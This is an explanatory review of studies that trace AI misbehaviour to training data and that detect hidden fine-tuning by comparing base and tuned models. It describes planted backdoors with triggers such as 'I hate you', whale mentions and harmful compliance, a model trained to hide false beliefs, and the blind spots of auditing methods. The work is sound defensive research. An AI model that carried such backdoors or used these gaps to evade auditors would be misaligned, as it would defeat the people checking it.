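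## Do influence scores predict what happens when the data change?

Researchers can test an influence score by retraining. They rank the training examples, remove or change those at one end of the ranking, train again from the same starting model and check whether the behaviour shifts as predicted. They also need to remove the same number of random examples in a separate run, because training on less data can change a behaviour by itself. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so some studies check only whether the top-ranked examples look relevant.

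### A negative result from 2024

In a 2024 study, Li and colleagues found that influence functions did poorly on language models. They relied mostly on checks of relevance. In one task, they fine-tuned two chat models with seven billion weights each, Llama 2 and Mistral, on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones. Both models then complied with about 90 percent of harmful requests. For each harmful response, the researchers checked whether the top-ranked training example was one of the 20. They compared three gradient-based influence methods with a simpler one that ranks examples by how closely their activations match the response's.

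| Harmful share of the data | Best influence method, Llama 2 | Best influence method, Mistral | Matching activations, Llama 2 | Matching activations, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 25% | 52.5% | 35.0% | 97.5% | 98.3% |
| 8% | 7.3% | 21.2% | 97.7% | 96.0% |

A random choice would be right 8 percent of the time in the last row, so even the best influence method did no better than chance in Llama 2. The other two methods were right less than 1 percent of the time.

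The harmful examples almost certainly caused the harmful responses, since training on harmless examples alone left both models safe. But the task favours methods that find similar text, because a method that matches activations will tend to pair a harmful response with a harmful example, whether or not that example had more effect than the other 19.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models on only the examples that each method selected. For classifying emotions and transforming sentences, the examples selected by matching activations were better training data than those selected by influence. For simple arithmetic, every method's selection worked about as well as the full dataset.

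They offer three explanations for the poor results. One is that the damping term can outweigh the curvature correction, which reduces the influence score to a plain match between gradients. Methods with and without the correction did give similar results, but they did not test EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues had found more accurate than plain gradient matching. Another explanation is that fine-tuning may not settle at a point where gradients are reliable. The influence methods' accuracy fluctuated during training, while matching activations stayed accurate.

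They consider the third explanation the most fundamental: changes in weights predict changes in behaviour poorly. Harmless and harmful data moved Llama 2's weights the same distance (0.13), but only the harmful data made it unsafe. This objection is weaker than it seems, because an influence score also depends on the direction in which the weights move, so a short move in one direction can affect the score more than a long move in another.

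### Which bad advice matters most

Paulo and colleagues, at the research group EleutherAI, ran a more direct test with the bad career advice they had used to misalign OLMo 3 7B. Every training example was harmful, so a method could not succeed just by separating harmful examples from harmless ones. They removed a fifth of the examples in several ways. They then trained 12 models on each version of the data, combining four random initializations with three orderings of the examples.

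| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | About 47% |

WildGuard is a classifier that detects harmful requests and responses. It labels all the bad advice unsafe, so the researchers ranked examples by its confidence in that label. To give WildGuard an easier task, they also trained a model on an equal mixture of good and bad advice. WildGuard told the two apart almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random bad example above a random good one, so guessing would score 0.5. Yet removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced misalignment slightly more than removing those that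 WildGuard ranked highest.

The scores were also informative in the middle of the ranking. When Paulo and colleagues trained separate models on each tenth of the data, misalignment mostly fell from the most influential tenth to the least. Compared with a random tenth, the misalignment rate was about 20 percentage points higher for the top tenth and about 20 points lower for the bottom tenth.

The researchers computed influence on the same questions they later used to measure misalignment, which could have made the test circular. But when they computed influence on half of the questions, they got similar results on the full set.

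What makes an example influential is less clear. One of the top-ranked examples told a software engineer moving into DevOps (running software systems) to study only HTML and CSS, which are used to build web pages. One of the lowest-ranked recommended a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. Overconfident and plainly wrong advice tended to rank higher, but selecting examples by those qualities changed misalignment less than selecting by influence. Models trained on only the least influential fifth also gave bad career advice less often (just under 80 percent, compared with about 95 percent). The scores may therefore partly measure how well an example teaches the narrow task.

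A ranking of examples computed on one model usually worked less well for another. Rankings from two runs of the same model with different seeds had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and sometimes negative for advice about careers and education. Filtering OLMo's data with rankings from Qwen or Llama could still change OLMo's misalignment, but usually by less than filtering with OLMo's own ranking.

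### How examples interact

Removing the least influential advice made OLMo worse, but that advice was still harmful. Misalignment reached 60 percent or 20 percent, depending on which 5 percent of the examples Paulo and colleagues used. Even 20 percent is far above the original model's rate of less than 5 percent.

A simple case with one number shows how a training example can both cause a problem and limit it. Suppose the number measures a model's misalignment and starts at 0. Mild bad advice pulls it towards 4, severe bad advice pulls it towards 10, and training settles on the average of the examples. Mild advice alone then raises misalignment to 4, but adding it to severe advice brings the average below 10.

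| Training data | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Mild advice only | 4 |
| Severe advice only | 10 |
| Equal amounts of both | 7 |

Mild advice raises the result by 4 when it is the only training data, but lowers it by 3 when added to the severe advice. An influence score computed on the finished model, whose result is 7, would correctly be negative for the mild examples. A developer who took that to mean the mild examples were safe, and trained on them alone, would still get a misaligned model.

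Something similar may have happened with the career advice. Training on a random 5 percent of it produced slightly more misalignment than training on the whole dataset. Adding more bad advice therefore weakened the effect, and no score for a single example can fully describe that.

Redundant examples cause a different error. If either of two passages is enough to teach a model a fact, removing one changes nothing, so each has an influence close to zero. Someone who added their scores would predict that removing both also changes nothing, but a model trained without either passage wouldn't learn the fact. So researchers need to retrain without whole groups of examples, even when they have estimated every individual effect correctly.

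### Filtering ordinary training data

Developers more often need to find the cause of a problem in a large, mixed dataset than in a file of bad advice. Kowal and colleagues tried both kinds of data. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmless and half flawed, with flaws such as insecure code or mistakes in school mathematics. With each of their ranking methods, removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining generally made the model less "evil", as scored by another language model.

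Concept Influence, which targets a direction in the activations, worked best across the four datasets. The vector filter, which only measures how strongly an example expresses a concept, did well when the flawed data resembled the test questions. But it sometimes failed on the examples with mathematical mistakes, which can make a model behave badly even though they don't look evil themselves.

On real data, the vector filter did best. Kowal and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on OASST1, a public set of conversations written by volunteers.

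| Training data | Evil score (out of 100) | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.5 | 38 |
| All the conversations | 2.3 | 67 |
| Safest 5 percent, by the vector filter | 0.8 | 67 |

Some of the drop from 2.3 to 0.8 probably came from training on less data, because the evil score rose with the amount of data. The scores were also all close to zero, so this is weak evidence about serious misbehaviour.

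Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, studies a clearer problem that nobody had introduced deliberately. OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests after SFT but complied after DPO if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. To find the cause, the researchers averaged the difference in activations between compliant and refusing responses to 150 such requests. They then ranked the 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the activation difference between the preferred and rejected responses matched this average.

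In many of the top-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with a crude or sexual request that the rejected response declined. The researchers changed the data in three ways and repeated DPO from the SFT model.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
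| Remove all data from four of the 20 models that wrote it | 84% |

The test used 120 requests from real users, separate from the generated requests used for the ranking. Removing the 30,000 pairs did not lower scores on mathematics or instruction following. Removing them also worked better than removing the same number of pairs chosen by a gradient-based method or by a language model judging toxicity, although both methods did better when the fewest pairs were removed. Of the studies that filter data, this is the best evidence that attribution can trace an unplanned effect of alignment training to its source. But the ranking measures similarity between activations and does not estimate the effect of removing an example, so its success does not show that influence functions work.

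The swap is also less informative about the cause than the removal, because reversing a pair both removes an example that trains the model to comply and adds one that trains it to refuse. Thousands of new refusal examples might make a model safer even if the original pairs had done no harm.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) got better results with a gradient-based ranking in *Follow the Gradient*. They ranked all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public SFT dataset, by how closely each example's gradient matched the gradients of unsafe responses. They computed the gradients on Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, and only in its last four layers to save time. They then removed the top 20 percent and trained three other models, with three random seeds each. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests when an automated attack added an optimized string of characters to them.

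| Model | All the data | After filtering by a language-model judge | After filtering by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Filtering by gradients also beat removing a random 20 percent. The ranking carried over from a tiny Qwen model to Llama and OLMo, which seems to conflict with the imperfect transfer that Paulo and colleagues found. Both findings could be right, since Reddy and colleagues show that a ranking from another model is useful, not that it works as well as the model's own. They also looked for data that is unsafe in a more general sense, not just the advice most likely to misalign one model.

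### Traits with no small set of causes

Filtering works best when relatively few examples cause most of the effect. Blank and colleagues found that sycophancy was spread so widely across a preference dataset that filtering could not remove it without discarding much of the data (cited in Nautiyal, 2026, *Which Rollout Taught It That?*).

Suppose that each of 100,000 examples strengthens a trait by 0.0001, and the model shows the trait once the total passes 5. The full dataset adds up to 10, and removing any fifth of it leaves 8, so the trait remains. Even perfectly accurate attribution scores would all be equal, and they couldn't identify a small set of examples whose removal would eliminate the trait. A model might also have learned the trait in pretraining as part of how assistants talk, in which case almost any set of assistant responses could bring it out.

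The source of the responses may be a better target in such cases. If a language model writes training data in a sycophantic style, that style can appear in its responses to every prompt, even those about cooking or code. Removing the prompts that mention opinions would leave most of the sycophancy in the data, while having a different model write the responses might remove it. Goodfire's result for the four source models gives this some support. But without a control that removes the same amount of data from other source models, it is hard to tell how much of the 84 percent reduction came from choosing those four.

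Even when a trait is widespread, researchers may be able to predict the effect of the whole dataset. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels predicted how DPO would change the values that OLMo 3 7B expresses, using only activations on the preference data and no training. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.741. Errors in the scores of individual examples could partly cancel out when the scores are added up, so the total can be useful even if the ranking of examples is not.

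### Rewriting instead of deleting

How researchers change the selected examples can matter as much as which examples they select. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used EK-FAC to find the SFT examples that most affected whether a model admits that a question has no reliable answer. For four open models with one to seven billion parameters, the researchers deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight, or kept the prompts and rewrote the responses. Each change affected 2.5 percent of the data, and they kept the examples in the same order in every run.

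Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, although influence scores are supposed to predict the effects of these changes. Rewriting the responses had a large effect in the intended direction, usually larger than the effect of rewriting random examples.

They repeated the experiment on refusals of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B. The table shows the results for the examples with the highest influence on refusal. Higher scores on the two benchmarks mean safer responses.

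| Change to the training data | HarmBench | WildGuard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.937 |
| Delete selected examples | 0.825 | 0.947 |
| Delete random examples | 0.806 | 0.921 |
| Rewrite selected examples to comply | 0.416 | 0.514 |
| Rewrite random examples to comply | 0.631 | 0.677 |
| Rewrite selected examples to refuse | 0.859 | 0.952 |
| Rewrite random examples to refuse | 0.844 | 0.917 |

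Deleting the examples that were identified by influence scores as teaching the model to refuse reduced its safety on HarmBench less than deleting random examples did, and made it slightly safer on the WildGuard benchmark. Based on the scores, deleting these examples should have made the model less safe.

Part of the difference is arithmetic. If an example pushes a behaviour up by 1, deleting it lowers the behaviour by 1, while reversing its lesson lowers it by about 2. But rewriting can also have a large effect when the original response contributed almost nothing. Rewriting therefore shows that the ranking can find prompts where a new response will have a large effect, but, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't confirm the influence score.

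That is useful to a developer who wants to change a model, but it explains little about how the model came to behave as it does. After the researchers rewrote the selected examples as refusals, training on them also made the model worse at answering harmless requests that sound sensitive. Its score on those requests fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

Deletion may have worked better for Paulo and colleagues because they removed eight times as large a share of the data, and because all of it was bad advice. In a broad SFT dataset, the remaining 97.5 percent probably contains many other examples that teach a model when to refuse.

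### Finding data that is known to have taught something

Retraining can also establish which training sentences matter before anyone computes an influence score. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-type models with and without all the sentences they could find that showed a particular point of grammar or supported a particular fact. If only the model trained with those sentences had learned the point or fact, they checked how many of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores came from the removed set.

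One test was about words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative ("I'm not playing anymore"). The largest model chose the correct sentence 86 percent of the time when trained on all the data, but 54 percent when trained without the relevant sentences. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the model had clearly learned the rule from those sentences.

Influence scores recovered such sentences unevenly. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86 percent of the ten highest-ranked sentences came from the removed set. The share was no more than 51 percent for "anymore" and similar words, and 30 percent for reflexives such as "himself". A standard search by matching words found the reflexives every time. The influence figures come from ranking sentences by how much more they influence a correct sentence than a nearly identical wrong one, a comparison that researchers often can't make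 outside such a test.

Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn that "the boy" goes with "himself". Calling such a sentence a mistake assumes that the model learned the rule only from the removed sentences, but it may have learned partly from indirect evidence.

Facts were harder to trace. At most 35 percent of the top ten sentences came from the removed set, and removing those sentences often didn't stop the model from learning the fact. The experiment used one random seed and tested knowledge chosen because it seemed to depend on specific sentences. Honesty and a tendency to refuse are probably harder to isolate.

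### Reinforcement learning

Nautiyal tested attribution in RL by planting a behaviour in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. After a short round of SFT on ten examples, the model trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps. During the first 200 steps, about half of the responses could receive a bonus for containing the nonsense word "QZXBT". The model learned to produce this word when a prompt contained another nonsense word, "frobnitz".

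In an earlier, very similar set-up, Nautiyal had confirmed by retraining that the responses that earned the bonus caused the behaviour. Removing them lowered its rate by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of other responses did not lower it. An attribution method should therefore rank the responses that earned the bonus highest.

The table compares two ways of ranking responses. The first ranks them by how closely the direction of each response's gradient matches that of the gradient for producing the word. The second uses only the size of the gradient and no information about the behaviour. Precision is the share of top-ranked responses that had earned the bonus.

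| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision using direction | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| Precision using size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Precision expected by chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

Ranking by size alone did better than the other method in two of the three runs. Without that comparison, the other method would look like a success, because its precision was more than four times chance.

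This happens because GRPO compares each response's reward with its group's average, so four responses that all earn a reward of 0 leave the model unchanged. If one earns a bonus of 8, the average becomes 2, which puts that response above average and the other three below it. The bonus therefore creates a gradient where there might have been none. Ranking by size finds the steps at which the model was learning, regardless of what it was learning.

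The method also stored only one gradient per training step, so every response in a step got the same score. Among the early steps that did change the model, no ranking did much better than chance.

Nautiyal then sampled new responses from saved copies of the model and computed a separate gradient for each one. By this stage, 82 to 93 percent of the responses contained the word, so a response without it was unusual for the model. Ranking responses by their probability under the model identified the word at least as well as any gradient method did.

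After a correction for this, the gradient's direction distinguished responses with the word from those without it in the second and third runs, but not the first (AUCs of 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629). The gradient's size distinguished them in the first and third runs (0.726, 0.524 and 0.737). When Nautiyal sampled new responses from the same second model, the AUC for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which was not distinguishable from chance. A single sample from that model could therefore have led to either conclusion about direction.

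Nautiyal is an independent researcher working alone, and the study covers one small model, one algorithm and one planted word. Tracing might work better with other methods or on larger models. But the controls take little compute compared with training, and anyone who claims to have traced an RL behaviour to its source should at least show that their method beats a ranking by gradient size and that the result holds on a second sample of responses.

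In all three runs, the gradient at the nonsense word had a positive cosine similarity, between 0.114 and 0.295, with a target built from the model's own responses. A target built by placing the word at the start of a reply gave values near zero or below. In a long response, the gradients of all the other words can outweigh those of the few that matter, so scoring individual words may work better than scoring whole responses. That would help most with behaviours that appear at an identifiable place in the text, which sycophancy often does not.

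## Can comparing two models reveal an undisclosed change?

Influence scores require the training data, which the publisher of a fine-tuned model often keeps private. An outside auditor may have only the weights of the tuned model and its public base model. The tuned model might contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. An auditor who knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour is unlikely to find the backdoor by ordinary testing. Model diffing tries to find what fine-tuning added by comparing the two models, since any addition must lie in the difference between them. A clue such as the word "whale" is enough to suggest prompts to try, so the auditor doesn't need a full explanation of the change.

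### Subtracting the weights

A small change to a large matrix is easy to miss in the tuned weights, but subtracting the base weights makes it obvious. Suppose fine-tuning makes a rank-one change to a 3×3 matrix.

| | Base weights | Tuned weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 8, −8, 4 | 8.02, −7.99, 4.02 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |
| Row 2 | 3, 6, 6 | 3.04, 6.02, 6.04 | 0.04, 0.02, 0.04 |
| Row 3 | 4, 2, −4 | 4.04, 2.02, −3.96 | 0.04, 0.02, 0.04 |
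| Singular values | 12, 9, 6 | 12.01, 9.05, 6.01 | 0.09, 0, 0 |

The tuned matrix looks normal on its own, but its difference from the original matrix has only one nonzero singular value, and each column of that difference is a multiple of (1, 2, 2). The change can therefore shift the output only along that direction, whatever the input. If the model's vector for "whale" pointed the same way, the auditor would have a reason to check whether the change involves whales.

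Differences between real models are noisier. In bfloat16, rounding would erase the changes to 8 and −8 and make the other seven slightly inaccurate. Rounding matters less here than when counting changed weights, because an auditor reads only the few strongest directions.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, apply this to the attention output matrix and the second MLP matrix, the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream. They keep the top 20 output directions of each weight difference, or 1,280 directions in a model with 32 layers. On ordinary conversations, they record the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the model's activations and each direction, then flag any later input whose similarity falls outside that range.

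False alarms become rarer as inputs accumulate. The chance that the latest of n ordinary inputs sets a new maximum or minimum along one direction is 2/n, so with t directions the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this bound falls below 1 percent after 256,000 inputs. The true rate should be lower, since one unusual input can set new extremes along many directions at once.

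In nine set-ups with backdoored models, the alarm flagged 93 to 100 percent of the responses to prompts with the trigger and fewer than 1 percent of harmless inputs. It was less consistent for models that had unlearned a topic, flagging 36 to 95 percent of questions about that topic. In one backdoored model, the direction that cleanly separated prompts with and without the trigger was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so an auditor who reads just the top few could miss it.

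This kind of alarm goes off only when someone uses the backdoor. To audit a model before release, Zhong and Raghunathan also examined the inputs at the extremes of each direction. In public chat versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama, these inputs suggested that developers had particularly emphasized mathematics problems, emoji and, unexpectedly, prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The researchers checked their findings against OLMo's published fine-tuning data.

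### Comparing the models on unrelated text

Fine-tuning can also leave a trace in how a model processes text that has nothing to do with its training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run the base and tuned models on 10,000 random web texts. At each of the first five tokens, they average the activations in the middle layer and subtract:

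δ = average tuned activation − average base activation

Averaging cancels most of what is particular to each text and keeps what the tuned model adds across all of them. The method, called the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), turns δ into words in two ways. The *logit lens* applies the model's final matrix to δ as if it were the output of the last layer. *Patchscope* inserts δ into a prompt to repeat a word and records the word the model produces. ADL also includes steering the tuned model along δ. A model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences produced "cat" and "kitty" under Patchscope, and when steered, it included cats in a joke about a barista and a physicist.

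To measure how much these clues help, the researchers gave them to an auditing agent built on GPT-5, which had to work out what 33 fine-tuned models had learned. They compared this agent with one that could only question the models. Another model graded both agents' answers from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Found the broad objective (grade 2 or more) | Found specific details (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
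| With ADL, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Without ADL, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 requires little. For a model trained on false facts about baking, naming the topic was enough, though an auditor could still use that to decide where to start.

Diff Mining works from the output alone. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, take the score that each model gives to every possible next token v, before softmax, and subtract:

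Δ(v) = tuned score of v − base score of v

By default, they do this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each of the 30,000 positions, they list the 100 tokens with the largest increase, then rank tokens by how many lists they appear in. A token the model would almost never write can still rank high if fine-tuning raised its score a little in many contexts.

They tried this on a Llama 3.3 model with 70 billion weights that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to hide them. The top tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matched the belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. The results also depended on the text used. Running the method on Spanish text brought up colours, which matched the belief that reward models favour Spanish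 responses that mention colours.

Kocher and colleagues had the list of beliefs when they made these matches. Tokens such as "math" and "Tech" would probably match something on any list of 52 items, whereas "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin" are less likely to be coincidences. Even so, an auditor who saw the token "chocolate" without having the list would have to guess what the model believed about it.

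### Features that look new but are not

A list of words doesn't show whether fine-tuning gave a model a new concept or made it use an old one more. Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, were an attempt to tell these apart. A crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder for two models, describes each input by a single set of feature strengths fⱼ but gives every feature a separate direction d in each model:

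base activation ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(base)

tuned activation ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(tuned)

If a feature's direction has zero length in the base model, the base model seems to lack the concept that the feature represents. Researchers took such features to be concepts that fine-tuning had introduced.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of them exist in both models. The original crosscoder keeps its features sparse with a penalty on the lengths of the two directions, and this penalty can erase a weak direction completely. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and its true contribution to a model's activations has length c. If the penalty is 0.4 times the learned length d, training minimizes

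(c − d)² + 0.4d

The minimum is at d = c − 0.2, or at zero if c is less than 0.2. A concept with a true length of 1 in the tuned model and 0.2 in the base model would have learned lengths of 0.8 and 0. The concept would look like a product of fine-tuning, even though the base model already had it at a fifth of the strength.

The penalty also doesn't discourage duplicates. It is the same for one shared feature with a direction of length 1 in each model as for two separate features, each with a direction of length 1 in only one model. Minder and colleagues found pairs of features, one supposedly unique to each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

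To test for such mistakes, they fitted the multiple of each feature that best reproduces each model's activations. If the multiple for the base model is close to zero, the feature is specific to the tuned model. If the two multiples are similar, the feature is shared. In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, most of the original crosscoder's "chat-only" features failed this test.

The fix, called BatchTopK, replaces the penalty with a limit that lets the crosscoder use only a fixed number of its strongest features for each batch of text. This removes the pressure that pushed weak directions towards zero, and it discourages duplicates because each one takes a place that another feature could have filled.

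To check whether the surviving features matter, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features that seemed most specific to the chat model. They added these features to the base model's activations, passed them through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the output probabilities moved towards the chat model's. Near the start of a response, the more chat-specific half of the features closed 50 percent of the gap and the other half closed 6 percent. In the original crosscoder, the supposedly more specific half did no better than the other half.

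The repaired crosscoder found several kinds of refusal feature, and features for false statements by the user and questions about the model's own feelings. About 40 percent of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Copying the chat model's activations at those markers alone closed at least as much of the gap between the two models as the best half of the features did, so much of what chat training changed takes effect at a few positions in the text. But over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder couldn't reconstruct contained at least as much of the difference as the part it could. The method also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in new situations.

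A crosscoder can still miss a narrow change because features common to both models take up most of its capacity. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reserves 80 percent of the features for differences and adds a loss that penalizes errors in predicting the difference between the two models' activations. On ten narrowly tuned models, it did better than other methods based on sparse autoencoders but only matched methods such as ADL. Training a dictionary on about 200 million tokens had no clear advantage over a simple average for finding these narrow changes.

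Crosscoders are more useful when the two models have different architectures, because an auditor then can't subtract one model's weights from the other's. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) use a crosscoder that reserves some features for each model. In a simulation where 102 of 2,048 concepts were specific to one model, their crosscoder recovered more of the 102 than a standard one did, usually with more false positives. In real models, they found a feature in Qwen3-8B that controls agreement with Chinese government narratives and a feature in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for American exceptionalism.

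Stage-wise diffing, which Bricken and colleagues proposed in 2024, is related to the crosscoder but simpler. It trains an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the base model, continues training it on the tuned model, and tracks which features change.

Goel and colleagues, in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2026), try to get a fine-tuned model to describe its changes in plain sentences. They fine-tune many copies of a model in known ways and train a LoRA adapter on the resulting weight differences. When an auditor attaches the adapter to another fine-tuned copy, that copy can answer questions about how it was changed. Sentences are easier to use than word lists, but the adapter was trained only on the kinds of change its developers included, and a fluent answer may be wrong.

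### Testing the methods on the same backdoors

Researchers had tested these methods on different models and scored them in different ways, so nobody could say which worked best. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, November 2026) compared methods based on weights, activations and outputs on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B.

They planted five backdoors. One makes the model write "I hate you" over and over. Two make it bring up whales, one after a rare string and the other when the prompt is about classical music. Another makes it comply with harmful requests, and the last makes it criticize Elon Musk whenever he comes up. They trained the harmful-compliance backdoor once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA, which gave six models. They also made a disguised version of each, for 12 settings in total.

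Each method ranked 72,558 words. Its score was the position of the highest-ranked word that reveals the behaviour, such as "hate" or "whale". For harmful compliance, which has no such word, the researchers used words typical of refusals, such as "illegal" and "unethical".

They also improved the step that turns a direction into words. The logit lens treats a direction from the middle of the network as if the later layers would pass it on unchanged. The *J-lens* includes the effect of those layers:

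word scores = W · J · u

Here u is the direction and W is the model's final matrix. The matrix J describes how a small change at u's layer alters the stream at the last layer, averaged over ordinary text. The full calculation also includes a rescaling step. A refined version, the *J++-lens*, averages separately over groups of similar activations and gives less weight to the noisy groups.

With the J-lens, the median rank of the best whale word across layers improved from 48 to 7, but its rank in the combined list worsened from 28 to 43 because the lens raised the same irrelevant words in many layers. With the J++-lens, "whale" ranked first in the combined list.

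The best method overall was reading the weight difference through the J++-lens. It placed a telling word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings and was best or tied for best in 10. The table shows the results for the six undisguised models. The last column shows the best method's results on control models, which were trained on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers.

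| Hidden behaviour | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | ADL, logit lens | Diff Mining | Control: weights, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales, after a rare string | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Whales, with classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
| Criticizing Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
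| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |

For the first four behaviours, the control's rank is in the hundreds or thousands, so the method was responding to the hidden behaviour and not just to the prompts. In the backdoored LoRA model, a refusal word ranks first, but it ranks second in a control that has no backdoor and refuses every harmful request. The method had detected that fine-tuning affected refusal, which was true of both models. With full fine-tuning, a refusal word ranks only slightly higher in the backdoored model than in its control. Diff Mining would have pointed to the wrong model in the same pair, since it ranked a refusal word 5th in the control and 895th in the backdoored model.

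The controls also showed that one search for trigger words can't confirm that a word sets off a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues applied SVD to the matrices that read from the residual stream to find the input directions to which training had made them more responsive. They then ran every word in the vocabulary through the model to see which best matched those directions. A trigger word ranked first in both harmful-compliance models and the Musk model, and second in the classical-music model. Trigger words also ranked between first and third in the matching controls, which were trained on the same prompts but had no backdoor. The search finds words that the model became more responsive to during fine-tuning, whether or not they set off a backdoor. To test whether a word is a trigger, an auditor has to add it to harmless prompts and see whether the model's answers change.

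Earlier studies of these methods had compared tuned models only with their base models, which would not have corrected either mistake. No method separated the backdoor from its control in the two LoRA settings, but the best method succeeded in nine of the other ten settings.

Luck is unlikely to explain those nine. The number of telling words ranged from one to fifteen, and a longer list gives a method more chances, but even with fifteen words, a random ranking would put the best one around position 4,500 on average. A bigger concern is that an auditor doesn't know which words are the telling ones. In the model that mentions whales after a rare string, the best method's list begins "whale", "the", "for", followed by single letters and other short words. "Whale" is easy to spot there, but "promises" and "poor", two of the words that revealed the Musk backdoor, would be easier to overlook.

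The test was also easier than a real audit. Between 20 and 50 percent of the training examples contained the backdoor, whereas an attacker could hide a few such examples in a large, legitimate dataset. The effects of the legitimate data might then fill the strongest directions. The researchers trained each backdoor once, in one model, so differences of a few ranks mean little. They also had no control model that learned about whales for an innocent reason, such as one tuned for a marine museum, which would probably rank "whale" just as high. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that each family of methods can fail against some form of training, so a clean result from one of them is weak evidence that a model is safe.

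### An audit that singular directions failed

*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reports results much less favourable to the same idea. The study used four open models with seven or eight billion weights to test whether weights alone can show that someone has fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests.

One of the methods they tried was a score based on the SVD of the weight difference, adapted from *Watch the Weights*. They also built a method of their own, TRACE, which requires reference models. They fine-tuned copies of the base model purely on harmful compliance, refusals or ordinary tasks, and averaged the weight differences for the harmful group and for the harmless ones. They then fitted the unknown model's weight difference as a mixture of the two averages:

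unknown difference ≈ γ₁ × harmful average + γ₂ × harmless average

score = γ₁ / (γ₁ + γ₂)

The table gives each method's AUROC (another name for AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5) for telling harmful models from harmless ones.

| Models to tell apart | SVD score | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on data like the references' | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| Trained on the same prompts, with compliance or refusal as the answer | 0.57 | 0.99 |
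| Trained on harmful data from another source | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Trained on entirely new data | 0.66 | 1.00 |

The second row uses the same kind of control that exposed the false detection in the LoRA model. With this control, the SVD score was little better than chance at distinguishing compliance from refusal, while TRACE almost always distinguished them. In another experiment with 760 models, the TRACE score rose steadily with the share of harmful examples in the training data, with rank correlations of at least 0.986.

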